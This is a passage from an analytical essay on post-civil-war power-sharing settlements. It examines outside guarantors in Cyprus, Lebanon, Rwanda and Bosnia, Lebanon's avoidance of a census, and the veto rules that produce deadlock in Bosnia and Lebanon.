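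The parties did not divide neatly along ethnic lines over the quotas. UPRONA, the Tutsi-dominated former ruling party, wanted to keep them. DW's *Burundi : quid des quotas ethniques ?* (2023) quotes the leader of another party, Gabriel Banzawitonde, who wanted appointments based on ability instead. Africanews' *Burundi marks 33 years since Ndadaye's assassination amid concerns over democracy* (2026) reports that Banzawitonde later warned that the ruling party had tightened its control over the country. The head of a third party replied that Burundi had made progress towards pluralism. The settlement has faults, but it has prevented another war between Hutus and Tutsis on the scale of the 1990s, which counts in the quotas' favour.

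### When the junior partner gains

Hartzell and Mehler pair the victory of the CNDD-FDD, which began as a junior partner, with that of Nepal's Maoists. The Maoists ended their ten-year rebellion in 2006 and took about a quarter of the seats in an interim parliament. In April 2008 they won 220 of the 575 elected seats in a constituent assembly, more than the next two parties combined, and their leader, Prachanda, became prime minister. In May 2009 he tried to dismiss the army chief, but the president told the general to stay, and Prachanda resigned without having gained control of the army.

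Zimbabwe's MDC and Hungary's Smallholders had also won elections, but neither had troops. The rebels in Burundi and Nepal could threaten to go back to war if the government cancelled a vote or ignored the result. Two successes are a small basis for generalising, and both movements also had large groups of voters whom earlier governments had neglected. Still, the comparison fits Meng and colleagues' argument that a partner needs some way to punish cheating.

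Sudan's 2005 peace agreement let a junior partner gain by leaving. The southern rebels, the SPLM, received only 28 percent of the posts in the national government, but they also got a self-governing region, their own army and a referendum on independence. Almost 99 percent of southern voters chose independence in 2011. Salva Kiir, who led the SPLM during those years, was Sudan's first vice president, the post Machar later held under him in South Sudan. Kiir kept a separate army throughout, whereas the 2018 agreement required Machar to merge his troops into a national force.

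## Can outside guarantors hold a settlement together?

A guarantor is an outside state or body that promises to enforce a settlement when nobody inside the country can. The political scientist Barbara Walter argues that civil wars almost never end in a lasting settlement without one.

*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) argues that the two sides in a civil war, unlike two states making peace, have to merge or disband their armies. A side that has disarmed can neither punish cheating nor survive an attack, so the two sides may keep fighting even after they have agreed on everything else. Disarming in stages helps little, because each side still reaches a point where it can't defend itself. Robert Mugabe, then a rebel leader in Zimbabwe, said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let his white opponent, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than win a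 majority and leave Smith the army.

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 of which included serious negotiations. Outsiders guaranteed the agreement in six, and by her count all six settlements ended the war for at least five years. Only two of the other 11 negotiations did so, in Colombia and Yemen, where the two sides had no organised armies of their own to disband.

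The guarantees varied widely in strength. In 1972 the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, only promised southern Sudan's rebels that they would be safe, but their agreement gave the South its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. The Lebanese agreements of 1958 and 1976 had much vaguer terms, and each needed more than 10,000 foreign soldiers. Walter concludes that a settlement needs less outside force if it leaves each side more strength of its own.

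The perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although the civil war went on until 1990. Outsiders may also prefer to guarantee agreements that would have lasted anyway. Walter replies that settlements in Uganda and Chad collapsed after promised peacekeepers failed to appear, even though the parties had already agreed on how to share power. But Britain and Canada may have declined to send troops to Uganda because they expected the deal to fail. That possibility is hard to rule out because, as Dwyer (2017) points out in *Window for Peace*, nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about.

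*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether settlements need forceful guarantees. El Salvador's 1992 settlement held with UN observers and police instead of combat troops.

Walter thinks a guarantee is credible only if the guarantor has its own interest in the outcome, has enough force to punish either side, and shows that it is willing to use that force. The guarantees in Cyprus, Lebanon, Rwanda and Bosnia met these conditions to very different degrees.

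| Settlement | Guarantor | Forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, 1960 | Greece, Turkey and Britain | 950 Greek and 650 Turkish soldiers, plus British bases | Breakdown in 1963, partition in 1974 |
| Lebanon, 1989 | Syria | Tens of thousands of soldiers | Peace under Syrian control until 2005 |
| Rwanda, 1993 | United Nations | About 2,500 peacekeepers | Genocide in 1994 |
| Bosnia, 1995 | NATO and a council of states | About 60,000 soldiers at first | No return to war, frequent deadlock |

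### Cyprus: guarantors on opposite sides

Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed Cyprus's independence and the basic articles of its constitution, and agreed to prevent both union with another country and partition. If anyone broke the treaty, the three had to consult each other. If they could not act together, each could act alone under Article IV, but only to restore "the state of affairs created by the present Treaty" (Turkish Foreign Ministry, *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus*). Article IV left open whether "action" included force, and the Government of Cyprus complains that the guarantors' rights were "vaguely defined".

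When the constitution broke down in December 1963, the guarantors could agree on a ceasefire but not on what should follow it. They set up a joint force under British command, though UNFICYP notes that British soldiers did almost all the patrolling. A January 1964 conference in London ended without agreement. President Makarios refused to accept a larger force unless the UN controlled it. Greece did not want to restore the Turkish Cypriots' vetoes, and Turkey could hardly have done so without invading. Britain had bases on the island to protect and little to gain from forcing the Greek Cypriots to take the Turkish Cypriots back into government.

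In July 1974 Greek officers in the Cypriot National Guard overthrew Makarios in order to unite the island with Greece. The military junta in Athens backed them, although Greece was one of the guarantors that had promised to protect Cyprus. Two days later Turkey's prime minister flew to London to propose joint action. Britain declined, apparently for political reasons, according to a legal opinion published by the Turkish Foreign Ministry. Turkish troops landed on 20 July.

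Turkey's first landing had some basis in Article IV, since the coup had plainly broken the treaty and Britain would not act. The second advance is much harder to defend. By the time peace talks in Geneva failed on 14 August, the coup had collapsed and Greece had a civilian government. Turkey then extended its control to more than a third of the island, which produced the partition that the treaty prohibited. Turkey's foreign ministry still cites the treaty to justify the operation (Cyprus Mail, *Turkey cites Treaty of Guarantee in July 20 message*, 2026).

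Walter does not think a guarantor has to be neutral. White Rhodesians, for example, found it easier to accept Zimbabwe's settlement because they thought Britain was on their side. But in Cyprus, Turkey's guarantee alarms Greek Cypriots because Turkey sides with Turkish Cypriots, who find the guarantee reassuring.

The dispute over the guarantee helped end the last full negotiations, at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, in 2017. The UN brought the two communities and the three guarantors together twice in 2025, but the meetings produced only small practical steps. In July 2026 the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, called Turkey's guarantee and military presence a red line and rejected the Greek Cypriot demand for "zero troops, zero guarantees" (Tekin, 2026, *Türkiye's guarantorship, military presence key to Turkish-Greek balance*).

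In November the Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, said that he and the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, had agreed to open two new crossing points. According to him, the Greek Cypriot side did not accept a UN plan for military cooperation and mine clearance in the buffer zone (Mynet, *KKTC Cumhurbaşkanı Erhürman, "Kıbrıs için yeni ve oyun değiştirici bir öneri sunduk"*). Full negotiations had not resumed, and a larger meeting that includes the guarantors and the EU is supposed to decide whether they will (Cyprus Mail, *Turkish FM Fidan meets Erhurman ahead of trilateral talks*, 2026). Greek Cypriots who want to end Turkey's guarantee therefore still need Turkey to agree.

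### Lebanon: a guarantor that became the ruler

Syria could enforce Lebanon's Taif Agreement without having to agree on a policy with rival guarantors. It also met all of Walter's conditions: it bordered Lebanon, wanted to keep hostile forces out of the country, and already had troops there. In October 1990 those troops drove General Michel Aoun, a Maronite who rejected the agreement, from the presidential palace. Most militias gave up their heavy weapons the following year.

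Under the Taif Agreement, Syrian troops were to help the Lebanese government extend its authority for up to two years and then pull back towards the east of the country, but they stayed in and around Beirut for much longer. Syrian intelligence officers settled disputes between Lebanese politicians and influenced who could stand for parliament. The constitution limited presidents to a single six-year term, but Syria had the Lebanese parliament extend the terms of two presidents, in 1995 and 2004. Christians and Muslims had equal numbers of seats throughout, but the most important decisions often depended on the Syrian government.

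It is difficult to judge how well the Taif Agreement worked. The war had ended, but Syrian troops were in Lebanon, so Lebanese leaders had few chances to show whether they would have kept the agreement on their own.

Syria's control ended after a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in February 2005. Huge protests in Beirut and pressure from abroad forced the last Syrian soldiers out in April. The quotas survived, but the balance of armed force was no longer the one the deputies at Taif had planned for. Syria had let Hezbollah, a Shia movement fighting Israel's occupation of the south, keep its weapons. In May 2008 Hezbollah's fighters seized much of west Beirut, and a deal in Qatar gave the movement and its allies enough cabinet seats to block major decisions.

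### Rwanda: too little force and too little interest

UN members were reluctant to fight for Rwanda's settlement. In the Arusha Accords, the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front had asked for a neutral force to guarantee security throughout the country and search for hidden weapons. In October 1993, the Security Council gave the UN mission, UNAMIR, a narrower job, mainly to help secure the capital and monitor the ceasefire. Eighteen American soldiers had just died in a battle in Somalia, and the US government wanted any new mission to be small and cheap.

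UNAMIR had about 2,500 lightly armed troops at full strength. In January 1994 its commander, General Roméo Dallaire, reported that an informant had described hidden weapons, plans to kill Tutsis, and a plan by extremists to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but UN headquarters told him this went beyond his mandate.

Belgium withdrew its contingent, the best equipped in the force, soon after the murder of ten of its soldiers on 7 April. France and Belgium flew in well-armed troops that month, but only to evacuate foreigners. On 21 April, two weeks into the genocide, the Security Council voted to cut UNAMIR to 270 people. In May it approved a force of 5,500, but most of them arrived after the genocide had ended.

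A weak guarantee can be worse than none if people rely on it. About 2,000 people took shelter with Belgian peacekeepers at a technical school in Kigali. The peacekeepers left on 11 April, and soldiers and militiamen then killed most of those who had sheltered there.

Rwanda also shows a problem with Walter's categories. In the 1997 article, 500 soldiers sent before a settlement takes effect count as a "moderate" guarantee. UNAMIR easily meets that standard, so Rwanda would be a guaranteed settlement that failed. Walter could reply that the Security Council never showed any willingness to use force. In the same article, Walter warns that guarantees from international organisations are less credible, because any hesitation by member states makes both sides doubt them. But if a guarantee counts only when the guarantor turns out to be determined, it is hard to know in advance which settlements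 are guaranteed.

Syria and the UN also failed for opposite reasons. A guarantor with a strong interest in the country is more likely to fight for the settlement, but also more likely to bend it to its own purposes. One with little interest is less threatening but more likely to leave.

### Bosnia: a guarantee that depends on foreign agreement

NATO began enforcing the Dayton Accords in Bosnia with about 60,000 soldiers, more than 20 times UNAMIR's strength. A foreign official called the High Representative oversees the civilian side of the settlement. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that supervises the High Representative, endorsed the office's power to impose laws and remove officials.

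In 2001, after the main Croat party declared self-government in Croat areas, the High Representative used this power to remove its leader, Ante Jelavić, from Bosnia's three-member presidency. Foreign officials, backed by NATO-led troops, then took over the bank that financed the movement, and the attempt at self-government failed. In June 2004 another High Representative removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day for failing to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal.

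Bosnia has not gone back to war, a better result than the other three guarantees produced. But the High Representative's powers also let local politicians avoid compromise. If they use their vetoes to block a necessary law, this foreign official may impose it and take the blame. Voters can't remove the High Representative, who has the final say.

The office has been without a permanent head since July 2026. Christian Schmidt, a German politician, announced his resignation in May, and his American deputy, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative on 1 July. The United States and Italy proposed the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi as the permanent successor, while France and Germany backed the French diplomat René Troccaz. The council missed its 14 July deadline, Mondo reported in *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu*. In December Crishock said he would stay until the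 council's members agreed on a successor, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority half of the country, had already refused to recognise Schmidt, as had Russia and China, because the UN Security Council never approved his appointment. Republika Srpska's prime minister, Savo Minić, argues in Mondo's *Minić* that any agreement reached inside Bosnia is better than an imposed decision. Its parliament has also demanded that the foreign judges leave Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Crishock replied that this would require amending the constitution.

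Milorad Dodik, the region's most powerful politician, claims that American pressure drove Schmidt out after a deal with Republika Srpska's leaders. Dodik has an obvious interest in presenting the departure as his victory. In 2025 a Bosnian court convicted him of defying Schmidt's decisions, and he lost the presidency of Republika Srpska. But the quarrel over a successor shows that the western guarantors are divided over Bosnia, even though Crishock keeps the office's full powers. Schmidt sees no danger of renewed fighting, but he warns in N1's *Schmidt* that political disputes are making citizens wonder whether the country will stay together.

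### Does a guarantee freeze outdated terms?

Even a guarantor that works as intended can leave a settlement at risk of later conflict by protecting terms that no longer match the local balance of strength. Suppose groups A and B each hold half of what they share, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. A's chance of winning alone has fallen to 0.3, but a guarantor's troops raise it to 0.5. B can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war, less than the half it already holds, so it keeps the peace. If the troops leave, B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and would rather fight.

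Without the guarantor, B could have demanded a slightly larger share each year as A grew weaker. Because neither side had to adjust while the guarantor's troops were there, the whole shift in power takes effect when they leave. If A expects them to leave, it may have a reason to attack first.

This is a serious objection to a permanent guarantee, but Walter's argument is mainly about the dangerous months when both sides disarm. Outside troops should stay until a new government and a new army exist, after which the settlement's own institutions should take over. Walter's *Committing to Peace* also treats power-sharing as a necessary addition to outside security guarantees.

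Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement followed roughly this plan. Britain and other Commonwealth countries sent about 1,200 soldiers to protect the rebels as they assembled, and withdrew them after the 1980 election. Whites, about 3 percent of the population, kept the right to fill 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house. Parliament abolished those seats in 1987, once the constitution allowed it, and no war followed. But many whites could move to Britain, and few declining groups have such an escape.

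Mugabe's Black opponents had less protection. From 1983 his army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where his main rival, Joshua Nkomo, had most of his support. Nkomo's party had been part of the first government after independence, and its fighters had disarmed or joined the new army under the settlement. The Commonwealth troops had been gone for almost three years when the killings began, and Britain did not send them back.

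## Can a settlement last by refusing to count people or to change?

Foreign troops can preserve a settlement after the balance of strength has shifted, but some countries try to preserve theirs without foreign troops. Lebanon has avoided an official count of its communities since 1932. Bosnia does count its people, but its three main groups can veto almost any change to the terms, and parliament has amended the 1995 constitution only once.

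### Whom did Lebanon's 1932 census count?

Muslim politicians asked for Lebanon's 1932 census. In 1930 and 1931 a Sunni deputy, Abdallah Beyhum, proposed bills for a new count, which he and his allies hoped would lead to a fairer division of power. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, describes the census, held early in the year, as rather chaotic. Some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, while others wanted to register as Syrians. The Maronite patriarch complained that officials were listing Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese. Muslim leaders objected to the inclusion of Armenian refugees, who were Christian.

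Christian and Muslim leaders also disagreed about whether to count emigrants. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's people had left in the decades before the First World War, mostly for the Americas, and most of them were Christian. The Christian share of the population therefore depended heavily on which emigrants were counted. Christian leaders wanted to include them because emigrants contributed to the country's wealth. Muslim leaders replied that most emigrants paid no tax in Lebanon.

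| Who is in the total | People | Christian | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 793,396 | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 861,399 | 52.5% | 46.3% |
| Residents and all emigrants | 1,048,383 | 58.5% | 40.4% |

Among residents, Christians had an absolute majority by 248 people. Nearly 32,000 of these Christians were Armenians, most of them refugees. Without the Armenians, Christians would have made up 48 percent of residents and Muslims 51 percent.

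President Charles Debbas settled on a figure close to the middle row. France had created Lebanese nationality on 30 August 1924, and Debbas decided that emigrants who had left before then could become Lebanese only if they came home for good. A 1934 law then allowed emigrants on the electoral rolls only if they paid tax. Jaulin argues that these two decisions helped to bring Muslim leaders into Lebanese politics. The politicians were adjusting the count and the bargain to fit each other, so that they could all accept the result.

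The census also left out people who lived in Lebanon. *The Lebanese census of 1932 revisited* (Maktabi, 1999) found that an unknown number of people whose families had been there for generations did not get citizenship because officials had not counted them as Lebanese. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Lebanon* (2002) explains that Bedouin counted only if they normally spent more than six months a year in the country, which many Sunni Bedouin could not prove.

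Maktabi concludes that Lebanon had a Muslim majority from the start, so there was "no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". Jaulin's tables show about 10,500 more Christians than Muslims among the residents. Both could be right if officials missed many more Muslims than Christians, but nobody can check that now. Jaulin rejects Maktabi's legal claim that the census rules let emigrants bypass the procedure for claiming Lebanese nationality.

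### Why has Lebanon not counted again?

Jaulin reports that Edward Spears, the British envoy, suggested the six-to-five ratio in 1943 for use until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. The ratio roughly matched the interim president's list of residents, which was 54 percent Christian but included people who had emigrated after August 1924. Bechara al-Khoury kept postponing the census after he became president, and the ratio lasted 46 years.

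Lebanon avoided a census mainly for fear of the result. Country Studies reports that Christians, especially Maronites, expected a Muslim majority to strip them of their privileges. In *Census of Residents* (2021), a Lebanese reform movement makes the harsher charge that the whole sectarian regime avoids a census because the results would threaten its survival. This seems partly fair, since leaders of every community owe their positions to the quotas, but ordinary Christians also had reason to worry about losing their guarantees.

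Rabih Haber, who runs the research company Statistics Lebanon, claimed in The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* that his company had counted every citizen, but he refused to share the data. He argued that if power were shared according to the true numbers, Muslims would dominate and "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". Maktabi told the magazine that the present system produces an "exclusionary stability" and that people exaggerate the danger of a census.

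Even without a census, politicians have kept changing who counts as Lebanese. A 1994 decree gave citizenship to 153,452 people. Marriages and births brought the number to about 202,500, of whom 78.5 percent were Muslim, according to The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects*. In 2015 parliament let people reclaim Lebanese nationality if they or certain relatives on their father's side appeared in the old registers. This law probably favours Christian families, since about 85 percent of the emigrants recorded in 1932 were Christian.

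### What happens when divided countries do count?

Nigeria's censuses show why a government might prefer not to count its people. At independence in 1960, the Northern Region had more than half the seats in the federal lower house because a colonial census had put more than half the population there. Early returns from a new count in 1962 suggested that the south had grown much faster. Northern officials then rechecked their figures and added more than eight million people. Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, a northerner, cancelled the census.

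A second count in 1963 again gave the North a majority. The Eastern Region's government rejected the result and challenged it in the Supreme Court, but lost. This quarrel was one of several that weakened Nigeria's first republic before the army overthrew it in 1966. The next census, in 1973, put the north's share at about 64 percent, and a new military government cancelled the figures in 1975.

The censuses of 1991 and 2006 had no questions on religion or ethnicity, but the disputes continued. In 2006 officials counted 9.4 million people in Kano, the largest northern state, and 9 million in Lagos, the commercial centre in the south-west. The Lagos government said its own count was 17.5 million. States receive federal money partly according to their population, so each has a reason to inflate its figures.

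North Macedonia's Ohrid Agreement, which ended an Albanian insurgency in 2001, gave official status to any language spoken by at least 20 percent of the population. Albanians made up 25 percent in the 2002 census, close enough to the threshold that both sides cared how officials counted emigrants. In October 2011 the census commission resigned during the count, partly over whether to include people who had been abroad for more than a year, and the government abandoned the census.

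North Macedonia held its census in 2021. Albanians made up 24.3 percent of residents, or 29.5 percent if emigrants who took part are included. Both figures were above the 20 percent threshold, so Albanians kept their language rights. The ten-year delay had guarded against the loss of those rights, and nobody could have been sure in 2011 that Albanians would keep them.

Bosnia's 2013 census was its first since the war. Beforehand, campaigners urged Muslims to register as Bosniaks instead of "Bosnians", which would have put them among the "Others". The results, published in 2016, showed that Bosniaks made up 50.1 percent of the population, Serbs 30.8 percent and Croats 15.4 percent. The number of Bosniaks was only about 4,000 more than half the population. Republika Srpska rejected the results, claiming they included some 196,000 people who did not live in Bosnia.

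The census gave the Bosniaks no extra seats in the national institutions, because Bosnia's main quotas are fixed. It strengthened their argument for changing the constitution but gave them no legal means to do so.

In November 2024, Iraq held its first nationwide census since 1987. The 1997 count had left out the Kurdish region, and later governments kept postponing a new one, largely because of Kirkuk, an oil-rich province claimed by Kurds, Arabs and Turkmen. The constitution had set a deadline of the end of 2007 for a census and a referendum on Kirkuk's future, but neither took place by then.

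The 2024 census form asked about religion but not about ethnicity or whether Muslims were Sunni or Shia. These omissions made the census possible because they kept it from producing an official count of Kurds or Shia. It still produced a total for each province, and Arab and Turkmen politicians accused Kurds of bringing people into Kirkuk to be there on census day. The Kurdish region turned out to have about 14 percent of Iraq's people, more than the 12.67 percent used to set its share of the federal budget, and Kurdish leaders soon asked for more money.

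### How does not counting affect the bargain?

Without a census, a growing community has no official figure to trigger a renegotiation. In the case of Spears's ratio, had al-Khoury held the promised census, he would have had to open talks on the seats or explain why he was ignoring the result. By postponing it he avoided both, and the Muslim parties that wanted a count had no fixed date to organise around.

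An official population figure may not be enough to change a settlement's terms, as Bosnia's census shows. Lebanon changed its ratio in 1989, after a war, without an official figure. Refusing to count people protects a settlement most when its rules refer to population, as Nigeria's formulas and North Macedonia's threshold do.

Each side can also exaggerate when there is no official figure. In 2023 Lebanon's caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, said on television that Christians were only 19.4 percent of the population and refused to name his source. L'Orient Today's *Mikati says ‘Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon’s population’* compares this with an estimate of 31.7 percent by Haber's company and with electoral rolls on which about 34 percent of voters are Christian. The state statistics office said it was not allowed to count people by religion.

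Sources disagree even about the results of the 1932 census. The Monthly has put the Christian share at 65 percent, higher than any total in Jaulin's tables, while Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) puts it at 58.7 percent.

In the bargaining model, exaggeration can lead to war if leaders believe it. Suppose a war between two equal groups would destroy a fifth of what they share. If each group puts its own chance of winning at 0.5, each will accept peace only if it gets at least 0.4 of the total, leaving 0.2 to spare. If each thinks its chance is 0.65, each needs at least 0.52, and no division can satisfy both.

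Lebanese leaders are probably not this badly informed. They can read the electoral rolls, and a public website maps the voters on them by religion and district. Marc Farra, who helped to build the site, described it to The Nation as an "effective census". The rolls include dead people and many emigrants, and they omit anyone under 21, but they leave little doubt that Muslims are a large majority of citizens. Refusing to count people now does more to stop anyone from turning the balance into an official claim than to hide it.

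### Bosnia's vetoes

Bosnia is made up of two entities, Republika Srpska and the Federation. Most people in the Federation are Bosniaks or Croats. Voters there elect a Bosniak and a Croat to the country's three-member presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. Two members can outvote the third, who then has three days to declare that the decision would destroy a vital interest of his or her entity. A Serb member's objection goes to Republika Srpska's parliament, and a Bosniak or Croat member's goes to the delegates of the same group in the Federation's parliament. If two-thirds of that parliament or group of delegates support the objection within ten days, the decision is void.

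The national parliament has two further vetoes.

- **The entity veto.** A law needs a majority that includes at least a third of the votes from each entity. If it falls short, the chamber's chair and deputy chairs have three days to win the missing approval. If they fail, two-thirds of the members from either entity can defeat the law. Republika Srpska has 14 of the 42 seats in the lower house, so ten members are enough.
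- **The vital-interest veto.** The upper house has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Three delegates from any group can declare that a bill would destroy their people's vital interest, a phrase the constitution does not define. The bill then needs a majority in each of the three groups. If another group disputes the objection and a joint committee cannot settle it, the Constitutional Court decides whether the procedure was valid.

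Politicians have blocked far more laws with the entity veto, perhaps because they do not have to give a reason or risk a court ruling. Three delegates from one group can also stop the upper house from meeting by staying away, since the quorum requires at least three from each group.

These rules exclude people as well as blocking laws, since only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs can sit in Bosnia's presidency or upper house. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights and won in December 2009. The court accepted that the exclusion had helped to end a war in 1995. But it thought power could be shared without a complete ban, and found that Bosnia had made enough progress since the war that it could no longer justify shutting out everyone else.

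One judge, Giovanni Bonello, disagreed strongly. He doubted that Bosnia was safe enough for the court to interfere with the arrangement that had stopped the killing. Bosnia has not gone back to war, but it has not carried out the ruling either, so his concern has not been tested.

More than 16 years later, the exclusion remains. The court has since ruled against Bosnia in similar cases, including that of Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak who could not run for the presidency because he lived in Republika Srpska. Fewer than 4 percent of people in the 2013 census were outside the three main groups, so letting them run might seem a small concession.

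The Croat seat is the harder problem. Bosniaks outnumber Croats in the Federation by about three to one, and any voter there can vote for the Croat member. Željko Komšić won the seat four times between 2006 and 2022, and many Croats believe he won because of Bosniak votes. The main Croat party will not support new rules unless they give Croat voters control of the seat. Bosniak parties reply that this would deepen the ethnic divisions that the court told Bosnia to reduce.

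The dispute also stopped the Federation from forming a government after the 2018 election, so ministers who had taken office in 2015 stayed through the entire parliamentary term, until 2023. An earlier attempt at constitutional reform, in April 2006, failed in the lower house by two votes.

### Lebanon without a president

Lebanon's parliament elects the president. A candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of all deputies to win in the first round, and politicians treat the same number as the quorum. Parliament has 128 seats, so 43 deputies can stop an election by staying away. Since the Taif Agreement, such boycotts have left the presidency empty for long periods.

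| Vacancy | Length | Next president |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to May 2008 | 6 months | Michel Suleiman |
| May 2014 to October 2016 | 29 months | Michel Aoun |
| October 2022 to January 2025 | 26 months | Joseph Aoun |

Lebanon had no president for about 30 percent of the time between the start of the first vacancy and the end of the last. All three men elected had commanded the army. Syrian troops had driven one of them, Michel Aoun, from the presidential palace in 1990.

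A high quorum should make the communities agree on a president they can all accept, but changes in armed strength or foreign pressure did much to end the first and third vacancies. The first ended after Hezbollah's fighters took over west Beirut. L'Orient Today's *Army Chief Joseph Aoun elected 14th president of Lebanon* (2025) reports that 12 attempts to elect a president failed during the third. By January 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, and the movement's preferred candidate withdrew. The United States, France and Saudi Arabia supported Joseph Aoun, according to the BBC's *Army chief elected Lebanon's president after years of deadlock* (2025).

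A vacancy also limits the rest of the government. International IDEA's *Lebanon* (2025) notes that the country spent more than two years under a caretaker cabinet with restricted powers. That cabinet ran a state that had defaulted on its debts in 2020 and still needed to repair its banks.

Parliament has also extended its own term. Deputies elected in 2009 for four years postponed elections in 2013, 2014 and 2017, and voters did not choose their successors until 2018. In March 2026, with Israel bombing Beirut's suburbs, deputies postponed the May election for two years. The vote was 76 to 41, with four abstentions, according to Shafaq News' *Lebanon cancels parliamentary elections as Israeli war intensifies*.

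The war made a May election very difficult, but it does not explain why the delay had to be two years. Outlook India's *Lebanon Extends Parliament Term by Two Years* reports that Samir Geagea, leader of the Lebanese Forces, a Christian party, accused some parties of clinging to power, and that his bloc proposed six months instead. Hezbollah's deputies backed the two-year extension. But *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026) cites a diplomat who told AFP that Hezbollah's opponents had also wanted a postponement before the war began. By October people were discussing extending parliament's term to 2030, though Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu’en 2030 ?* (2026) found no decision or agreement to do so.

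The cabinet is also hard to change. Leaders had considered a reshuffle before the war, but by September they thought it too risky during negotiations, according to Libnanews' *Le remaniement ministériel sort de l’agenda* (2026).

Lebanon's leaders have been bolder about weapons. In August 2025 the cabinet decided that only the state should be armed, and told the army to prepare a plan. The army said in January 2026 that it had largely finished the first phase, south of the Litani River. Later ceasefire terms created pilot zones that the army alone would control, but by mid-November nobody had certified any of the first zones as free of Hezbollah's weapons, according to Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*.

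Libnanews' *Lebanon* reports that Hezbollah rejects the plan and will discuss its weapons only after Israel withdraws and stops its attacks. In an interview covered by Naharnet's *Aoun says Hezbollah must disarm if it truly cares about Lebanon, Shiites* (2026), President Aoun replied that a country cannot have two sets of weapons and two authorities making decisions.

### Is deadlock cheaper than war?

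Bosnia is the strongest example for defenders of deadlock, because the war of 1992 to 1995 killed about 100,000 people and no number of blocked laws does comparable harm. Defenders also point out that the civil war in Syria did not restart the one in neighbouring Lebanon.

This defence assumes that reform carries a serious risk of war. Suppose deadlock costs a country 2 percent of its income each year, and a war would cost it 20 percent of one year's income. If an attempt at reform had a one in four chance of starting a war, the expected cost of trying would be 5 percent, less than three years of deadlock. If counting the deaths raised the cost of war to the equivalent of 200 percent, the expected cost would be 50 percent, or 25 years of deadlock. People who agree that deadlock is costly can disagree about reform because they fear war to different degrees. Nobody can measure the risk well,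 and leaders who benefit from the present terms have a reason to exaggerate it.

Politicians benefit from delay and obstruction. Lebanese deputies who postpone an election keep their own seats. In Bosnia, a party can block a law and then tell voters that it has protected them, even if the law had little to do with their safety. Vetoes also make it hard to tell who is responsible when nothing gets done. The fear of other communities may still be real, and voters have often re-elected the leaders who obstruct the most.

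Critics also argue that freezing a settlement leads to a larger breakdown later, because its terms drift further from the real balance each year. Lebanon only partly supports this. Christians have half the seats in parliament but make up about a third of registered voters. That gap is about 16 percentage points, up from perhaps seven when the civil war began in 1975. Yet no Muslim movement has taken up arms over those seats. The economic collapse that began in 2019 was a different kind of breakdown. It followed years of failure to control debt, including 12 years in which parliament passed no budget, and it ruined people in every community.

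The imbalance in weapons has been more dangerous than the imbalance in seats. For decades after Taif, Lebanese governments left Hezbollah's arsenal alone, partly because confronting it might have restarted the civil war. Lebanon's cabinet later ordered the group to disarm, but Hezbollah attacked Israel on 2 March 2026, after Israeli and American strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Within a week, Israel's attacks had killed at least 486 people in Lebanon, by the government's count, and more than 660,000 had registered as displaced.

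## Do self-adjusting rules outlast fixed quotas?

Lebanon's ratio of seats and Bosnia's three-member presidency stay the same until politicians agree to change them. Some places recalculate each side's share after every election or census, so nobody has to reopen the settlement when the numbers change. Northern Ireland does this for most of its ministries, and the Italian province of South Tyrol does it for public jobs. India also wrote a self-adjusting rule into its constitution, but its parliament suspended the rule in 1976.

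### Who decides which groups get a share?

Lijphart distinguishes between two ways of choosing the groups that share power. In pre-determination, the settlement names them, as Lebanon's and Cyprus's did. In self-determination, groups define themselves through elections, and any party that wins enough votes gets a share. Lijphart came to prefer self-determination because naming the groups puts people into categories they may reject and can shut out those who fit none of them, as Bosnia's constitution does. Naming groups also tends to come with fixed shares that go out of date.

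The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary make nearly the same distinction between corporate and liberal consociation. A corporate system gives shares of power to ethnic or religious groups on the assumption that those identities will last. A liberal system gives them to whatever parties voters choose, ethnic or not. Clingendael's *Lebanon’s rigid consociationalism* classifies Lebanon as corporate and Iraq as liberal.

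Lijphart supported his preference by comparing Malaysia's flexible coalition with the failures in Lebanon and Cyprus. The comparison is weak evidence because Horowitz denies that Malaysia's coalition was consociational in Lijphart's sense, and Cyprus's constitution broke down before its quotas could go out of date. A better argument is that groups change. Fakhoury quotes the historian Fawwaz Traboulsi, who calls Lebanon's communities "historical products". If he is right, a quota may help preserve the division it was meant to manage.

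*Iraq’s Constitution of 2005* traces part of the country's turmoil to power-sharing that was both liberal and temporary, which left Iraq without durable shared government at the centre. Iraqi politicians also developed fixed shares by custom, with a Kurdish president, a Shia prime minister and a Sunni speaker, although the constitution doesn't reserve these offices for any group.

A settlement can name its groups and still recalculate their shares, as South Tyrol's does.

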